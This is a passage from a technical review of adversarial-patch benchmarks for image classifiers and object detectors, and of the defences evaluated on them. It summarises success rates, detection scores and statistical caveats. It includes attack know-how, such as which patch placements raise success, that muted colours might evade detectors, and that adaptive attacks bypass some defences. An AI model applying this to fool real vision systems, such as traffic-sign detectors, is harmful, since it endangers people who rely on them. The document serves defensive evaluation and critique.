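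Pintor and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend the dataset for a quick first evaluation to identify promising defences. They say that attacking the model directly would give a more accurate result. They also note that the patches cover only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and come from a single attack method, though stronger ones may exist.

Kimhi and colleagues tested the effect of position by moving the patches across each picture in steps of two pixels and recording how an ordinary ResNet-50 labelled each version. At random positions, the electric guitar patch caused an error in 32 percent of the pictures that the model had classified correctly. But for 94 percent of pictures, it caused an error in at least one position. For the plate patch, the figures were 39 and 84 percent.

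These worst-case figures overstate what a real attacker could do, since nobody can place a sticker that precisely in every camera view. The optimised pattern may also contribute little to them. When Kimhi and colleagues shrank the two patches to 10 by 10 pixels, or 0.2 percent of the picture, they could still find a harmful position in about 70 percent of pictures. A plain square might also cause an error in at least one of the thousands of possible positions, but they did not test this. It is also unclear how many pictures the figures are based on. They report about 110 million predictions, less than 1 percent of the number needed to try every position, patch and size on all 50,000 pictures.

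A more realistic strategy is to place the patch over the main object. Kimhi and colleagues used a program that marks which parts of a picture belong to objects, then put the patch where it covered the most object area. This raised the plate patch's success rate on ResNet-50 from 39 to 46 percent without requiring access to the model. Tests that use ImageNet-Patch's random placement therefore underestimate how often even a fairly simple attack would succeed.

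### Vision transformers

All three source models and most of the models in the original table are convolutional networks. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide a picture into a grid of squares and relate every square to all the others.

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, a study of patches combined with image noise, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested the original ten patches on two transformers. They used 5,000 pictures from ImageNet100, a smaller version of ImageNet. Targeted success rates on the source models ranged from 26 percent for AlexNet to 58 percent for SqueezeNet, much the same as in the original test, so the patches appear to work as Pintor and colleagues reported.

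| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 82.7% | 60.9% | 7.0% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 85.1% | 82.7% | 0.7% |
| Swin-Tiny (transformer) | 85.7% | 83.7% | 0.7% |

Kumar and Agarwal write that the patches "transfer well across all models", but the patches had almost no effect on the two transformers. These lost 2 points of accuracy, which a model might lose if anything covered 5 percent of the picture. A test with fixed patches can't show whether transformers resist patches better in general or only resist those optimised on convolutional networks.

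One way to find out is to optimise patches on transformers. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) adapted an attack designed for convolutional object detectors to four versions of ViT-B/16, which they had retrained to decide whether a picture shows a person. They list a number of optimisation steps for each target transformer, so these were white-box attacks. The method transferred from convolutional networks to transformers, although they describe the patches themselves as transferring.

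The patches made one model miss 66.4 percent of the people and another 40.0 percent. Cools and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, the general training before a model learns a specific task, because the more resistant model was, by their account, pretrained on more pictures. That would fit the original ImageNet-Patch test, where two of the models trained on more data did well. But the comparison covers only two models, and the patch for the less resistant one had a third more optimisation steps.

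The other two transformers missed 99.97 and 65.2 percent of the people. The 65.2 percent figure is hard to interpret because the paper's results from before the attack imply that this model already missed 31 percent of the people.

These rates are not comparable with the 0.7 percent for ImageNet-Patch, because the patches filled 30 to 60 percent of the picture instead of 5 percent and the model chose between two labels instead of 1,000. A patch of that size could hide most of a person, and Cools and colleagues leave a comparison with random patches to future work. They also ran only digital tests. A more direct test would optimise patches of ImageNet-Patch's size on a transformer with all 1,000 labels, and paste random squares of the same size into the same pictures as a control.

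## Testing defences with the datasets, 2020 to 2026

Braunegg and colleagues were the first to test defences on APRICOT, their own dataset of patched pictures. They wanted to know whether the conspicuous look that helps a patch keep working once printed also makes it easy for a program to detect.

### Training a detector to find patches

APRICOT has no training photographs, so the team made synthetic ones by pasting patches onto COCO pictures at random positions, sizes and angles. They trained a Faster R-CNN detector to draw boxes around the patches, then tested it on APRICOT's 873 test photographs. They had not used this version of the detector to make any of APRICOT's patches.

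They scored the detector by average precision, which combines precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of the patches that it finds. A detector that reports only what it is surest of has high precision but low recall. To get a single score, the evaluator sorts the boxes from most to least confident and recalculates precision and recall after each one. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve,

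$$\mathrm{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

where $p(r)$ is the precision at recall $r$. Suppose that there are four patches and that the detector's five boxes, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 when it finds the first two patches and 0.75 when it finds the third, and it never finds the fourth. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69.

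The table gives the average precision on APRICOT, counting a box as correct if its IoU with the patch is at least 0.5.

| Patches pasted into the training pictures | Trained to find patches and COCO objects | Trained to find patches only |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, strong patterns only | 0.943 | 0.739 |
| Adversarial, mixed strengths | 0.937 | 0.615 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 0.936 | 0.478 |

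The detector trained on noise scored 0.936, although its training included no optimised patterns. It must have learned features that noise patches share with APRICOT's patches, which Braunegg and colleagues take to be shape, colour and strong texture. The 0.943 score is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognise an attack as such. An attacker might evade such a detector with muted colours, and a harmless bright poster might set it off. Most of the confident false alarms were colourful, highly textured objects.

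The optimised patterns did help detectors that learned to find only patches, which scored 0.739 with strong adversarial patches and 0.478 with noise. The gap nearly disappeared when detectors learned to find ordinary objects at the same time, probably because they learned which bright, textured things are not patches.

These scores are a poor guide to false alarms in ordinary use, because every APRICOT photograph contains a patch. A surveillance camera may record thousands of frames without a patch, and a defence could raise a false alarm on any of them.

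### Looking for anything unusual

A program trained on known patches may miss a new kind, so Braunegg and colleagues also tried methods that learn what ordinary pictures look like and flag anything that differs.

Two of these methods check a detector's output. The density method compares the network's internal features for a detection with those of ordinary detections that have the same label, so it might flag a "kite" whose features differ from those of other kites. The uncertainty method repeatedly switches off a random half of one layer and measures how much the predicted label varies. Both helped separate fooling events (APRICOT's term for confident false detections on a patch) from other detections. Combining them worked only slightly better than uncertainty alone.

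But only 273 of the 4,428 detections were fooling events, so even a fairly accurate method would raise many false alarms. A method that caught 80 percent of the fooling events and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the other detections would flag 218 fooling events and 831 other detections. The network's uncertainty may also be just as high for its ordinary mistakes, and Braunegg and colleagues say this needs more investigation.

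Another method examines the picture directly with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures rebuilds a patch badly, so a large error suggests a patch. The team shrank each photograph to 600 by 600 pixels and checked it in squares of 32 by 32, about seven of which would cover a typical APRICOT patch. The error predicted well which squares contained a patch, but it was also high for foliage and other fine natural textures.

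### Patches that a program has not seen

ImageNet-Patch's ten patches allow a simple test of whether a program can find unfamiliar patches. For their 2026 dataset, Kumar and Agarwal pasted each patch into 2,000 ImageNet and 2,000 COCO pictures, making 40,000 patched pictures. They used existing networks to extract features from each picture, then trained simple classifiers to separate clean from patched pictures.

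When Kumar and Agarwal used the same patch in training and testing, the best combination was correct about 99 percent of the time. When they trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, the best average accuracy was 80 percent on COCO and 77 percent on ImageNet. They warn that near-perfect scores on familiar patches can give "a false sense of security". Even the lower scores may overstate accuracy on patches made differently, since all ten patches come from the same method and the same three source models.

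They also added three kinds of random noise to the test pictures, which probably made the patches more effective. ResNet-50 gave the patch's target label for 7 percent of pictures without noise and 28 to 30 percent with it, and noise alone is unlikely to produce a chosen label. The model's accuracy on patched pictures also fell, from 61 percent to between 12 and 20 percent. The noise itself may have caused much of that fall, but the study has no results for noise without a patch.

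Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Lag, RAG*, tried to avoid retraining. Their program divides a picture into a grid and searches a database of known patches for anything similar. It then gives the closest matches to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, and prompts it to say whether the picture contains a patch. Their best reported accuracy was 98 percent with Google's Gemini 2.0 and 95 percent with an open model, UI-TARS-72B-DPO.

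The ImageNet-Patch part of their test used 400 pictures, half of them patched. Their database includes patches made with Brown and colleagues' method, which ImageNet-Patch also builds on, so the test patches were not an entirely new kind. They also used APRICOT's 873 test photographs, but all of these contain patches, so a program that always answered "yes" would get every one right.

### Blanking out the patch

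*Segment and Complete*, a defence from 2021, finds the patch, blacks it out and passes the picture to an unmodified detector. To do this, it has to identify which pixels belong to the patch, but APRICOT marks each patch only with a rectangle. Even viewed head-on, a circular patch fills only 79 percent of its rectangle. The team therefore outlined every patch by hand and released the outlines as APRICOT-Mask.

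The defence has two steps. A network first estimates which pixels belong to a patch. The researchers trained it partly on patterns optimised to fool it, so that an attacker could not easily hide a patch from it. The second step fills in any parts that the network missed, on the assumption that the patch is a square. The program considers every possible square and blacks out those that satisfy

$$\frac{d(\hat{M}, S)}{s^2} \le \gamma$$

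where $\hat{M}$ is the set of pixels that the network marked, $S$ is a square with sides of $s$ pixels, and $d$ is the number of pixels on which the two disagree. With $\gamma = 0.3$, for example, a patch of 100 by 100 pixels is certain to be covered completely if the network gets no more than 3,000 pixels wrong. The program starts with a small $\gamma$ and raises it until it finds a square or reaches a limit.

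*Segment and Complete* reports mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over the object classes, in digital tests on 1,000 COCO pictures. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 49 to 14. The defence raised it back to 45, compared with 37 for JPEG compression. The team also ran adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises the patch to defeat it. These lowered the score to 18 with JPEG compression, but only to 44 with the team's own defence.

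For the physical test, they reversed APRICOT's intended split. They trained the network on 742 photographs from the test part, used the other 131 to choose the best version, and measured success on the 138 development photographs. The targeted success rate fell from 7.97 percent (11 photographs) to 2.17 percent (3 photographs).

If exactly eight photographs changed, all in the defence's favour, chance would produce a result this one-sided less than 1 percent of the time. The defence therefore probably worked, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Even if the photographs were independent, a result of 3 in 138 would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.5 to 6 percent. They are not independent, because they show only six patches and were taken by two photographers.

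The test was also fairly easy for the defence. It had trained on 54 patches that Braunegg and colleagues made by the same method and printed on the same card as the six test patches. None of the patches could have been designed to evade the defence, because they date from 2019. For the same reason, no test on APRICOT's existing photographs can include an adaptive attack.

### Repainting the picture

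*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) replaces suspicious areas with new image content instead of blacking them out. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step and can fill a gap to match its surroundings. The program lays a 32-by-32 checkerboard over the picture and has the model repaint the black squares from the white ones, then the white from the black. It then sorts the pixels into two groups by how much they changed from the original. It keeps the repainted version only for the group that changed a lot, on the assumption that the model will not reproduce an adversarial pattern.

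They tested the method on APRICOT's 873 test photographs, using each patch against the type of detector it was made for. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks before and after the defence.

| Detector | Targeted, before | Targeted, after | Untargeted, before | Untargeted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17.1 | 1.7 | 58.9 | 32.7 |
| SSD | 1.7 | 0.3 | 31.5 | 17.1 |
| RetinaNet | 5.9 | 1.9 | 36.8 | 24.7 |
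| Overall | 8.2 | 1.3 | 42.4 | 24.8 |

Ma and colleagues call these white-box attacks, but they took their detectors from a different software library than Braunegg and colleagues had used to make the patches, so strictly speaking the attacks depended on transfer between versions of the same detector. Ma and colleagues adopt APRICOT's thresholds for confidence and IoU, but their stated definition omits APRICOT's limit on box size. They may therefore have counted some detections of larger objects behind a patch as successes, which could help explain why their untargeted success rate for Faster R-CNN is 59 percent, compared with APRICOT's 43 percent.

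Successful targeted attacks almost disappeared, but untargeted attacks still succeeded in a quarter of the photographs. As with APRICOT's own untargeted rates, some of these successes may be errors that any colourful card would have caused, and removing the adversarial pattern would not necessarily prevent them.

Ma and colleagues ran four other defences on the same photographs. *Segment and Complete* lowered targeted success to 3.0 percent but left untargeted success almost unchanged at 41.1 percent. For SSD, untargeted success rose from 31.5 to 43.7 percent. One likely reason is that the black shape the defence puts over a patch can itself look like an object. Ma and colleagues saw this happen with PAD, which also blacks out patches.

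DISPATCH was narrowly the best overall. NutNet, which uses an autoencoder to find blocks that look unlike ordinary images, had an untargeted rate of 25.0 percent, a difference of about two photographs from DISPATCH. PAD's targeted rate was 1.7 percent, a difference of three or four photographs from DISPATCH.

Ma and colleagues tested adaptive attacks only digitally, with patches that hide people. They optimised patches to fool the detector and to look the same after repainting, but these aims conflicted, which weakened the patches. With the defence in place, the detector's average precision stayed at about 0.90 for one type of patch and 0.84 to 0.87 for the other. Nobody has shown how well the defence would resist patches designed both to cause false detections and to survive repainting.

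### Ninety-four thousand digital pictures

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, from 2025, introduced APDE, a much larger dataset of 94,000 pictures, and used it to compare 11 defences. The team made 94 patches with 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, then pasted them into pictures from COCO and INRIA-Person, a collection of pedestrian photographs.

APRICOT has been criticised for its small size, its limited range of attacks and not categorising patches by the detector they target. The last criticism is mistaken, because APRICOT's annotations name the model each patch was made to attack. But the range of attacks is narrow, as the dataset covers only one attack method and three detectors and has no patches that hide real objects.

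In the main comparison, patches that hide people lowered the average precision for people to 31 percent. NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard (a detector trained to find patches) each raised it to about 76 percent, while *Segment and Complete* raised it to 61 percent. PAD took about 30 seconds per picture, which is too slow for live video.

NAPGuard located the patches far more accurately than any other defence, but NutNet, which was only average at this, had the lowest attack success rate. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* concludes that accuracy in locating patches is a poor measure of a defence. NutNet's advantage was small, and NAPGuard had the higher average precision on five of the 11 detectors, but the results show that a defence can work well without precise outlines. Removing part of a patch may be enough to disable it, and a defence that removes the patch along with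 part of the person may still fail. The high scores for finding patches in APRICOT therefore do not show how well a detector would work once a program had removed the patches.

Patches made to look natural, such as pictures of dogs, were the hardest to remove. *Segment and Complete* made no difference against one method of making such patches; average precision was 73 percent with or without it. But natural-looking patches did less damage than more garish ones, which lowered undefended average precision to between 34 and 44 percent.

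Adaptive attacks defeated many of the defences. They easily bypassed *Segment and Complete*, although its developers had found it robust to such attacks. PAD held up well, which the team attributes to the difficulty of optimising a patch through PAD's complex segmentation model. PAD may be hard to attack, or nobody may have found the right method yet.

Training on APDE's varied patches also improved three of the defences by about 15 percentage points on average. The gains against attack methods left out of the training data were uneven. Against one such method, *Segment and Complete* rose from 4 to 71 percent, while another defence rose only from 18 to 22 percent.

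APDE's 94,000 images are enough for precise comparisons between defences, but they are all digital. For a physical test, the team printed 30 patches and recorded 540 frames at different distances, angles and light levels, about half as many images as APRICOT has, spread over more controlled conditions. Defences that did well digitally generally did well here too, but PAD, one of the leading defences in the digital tests, fell behind many of the others because it often misidentified people as patches. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of head-on, where average precision was 30 to 50 percent lower than at other angles.

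### Patches rendered onto real traffic signs

REAP is a compromise between pasting patches and printing them. It simulates how a sticker would look on each of 14,651 real traffic signs in street photographs. It uses four points on the sign to calculate the perspective, and the sign's brightest and darkest areas to estimate the lighting. The lighting step changes each pixel value $P$ of the patch to $\alpha P + \beta$, where $\alpha$ adjusts the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness.

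Unlike APRICOT, REAP allows adaptive attacks, because researchers can optimise new patches through this whole process. To check its realism, the team took 44 pairs of photographs of signs, with and without a printed patch, and rendered the same patch onto the photographs without one. Rendering the patch in full perspective reduced the average error in its corner positions by about a third compared with only moving and resizing it. The team compared the position and colour of the rendered and printed patches, but did not report whether detectors responded to both in the same way.

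*REAP* compares this method with a simpler test, common in earlier work, that pastes a drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds. The table gives the percentage of signs that a detector detected without a patch but missed or mislabelled with a 10-inch (25-centimetre) square patch on them.

| Detector | Drawn signs | Real signs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73 | 39 |
| YOLOF | 89 | 39 |
| DINO | 57 | 28 |
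| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 44 | 5 |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73 | 13 |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 23 | 0.1 |

The simple test overestimated how well the attack worked on every detector and failed to predict which kinds of sign would be easiest to attack. Lighting accounted for a good part of the difference. When the team left out the lighting step, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Larger patches were still effective, with two 10-by-20-inch stickers succeeding against the ordinary detectors on 82 to 86 percent of real signs.

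Adversarial training looks much more effective on REAP than it did on ImageNet-Patch. The models in the ImageNet-Patch test had trained on slight changes to the whole image, while REAP's detectors trained on patches. But on REAP's full benchmark of 100 sign classes, the adversarially trained DINO missed 9.4 percent of signs without a patch and only 1.8 percent with one. The REAP team suspects that it had overfitted to the patches in its training data.

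They therefore tried a stronger attack, optimising a separate patch for each sign. The attack success rate rose from 5 to 16 percent on the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN and from 0.1 to 2.7 percent on DINO. The defence still worked in most cases, but the team wants further research before anyone relies on it.
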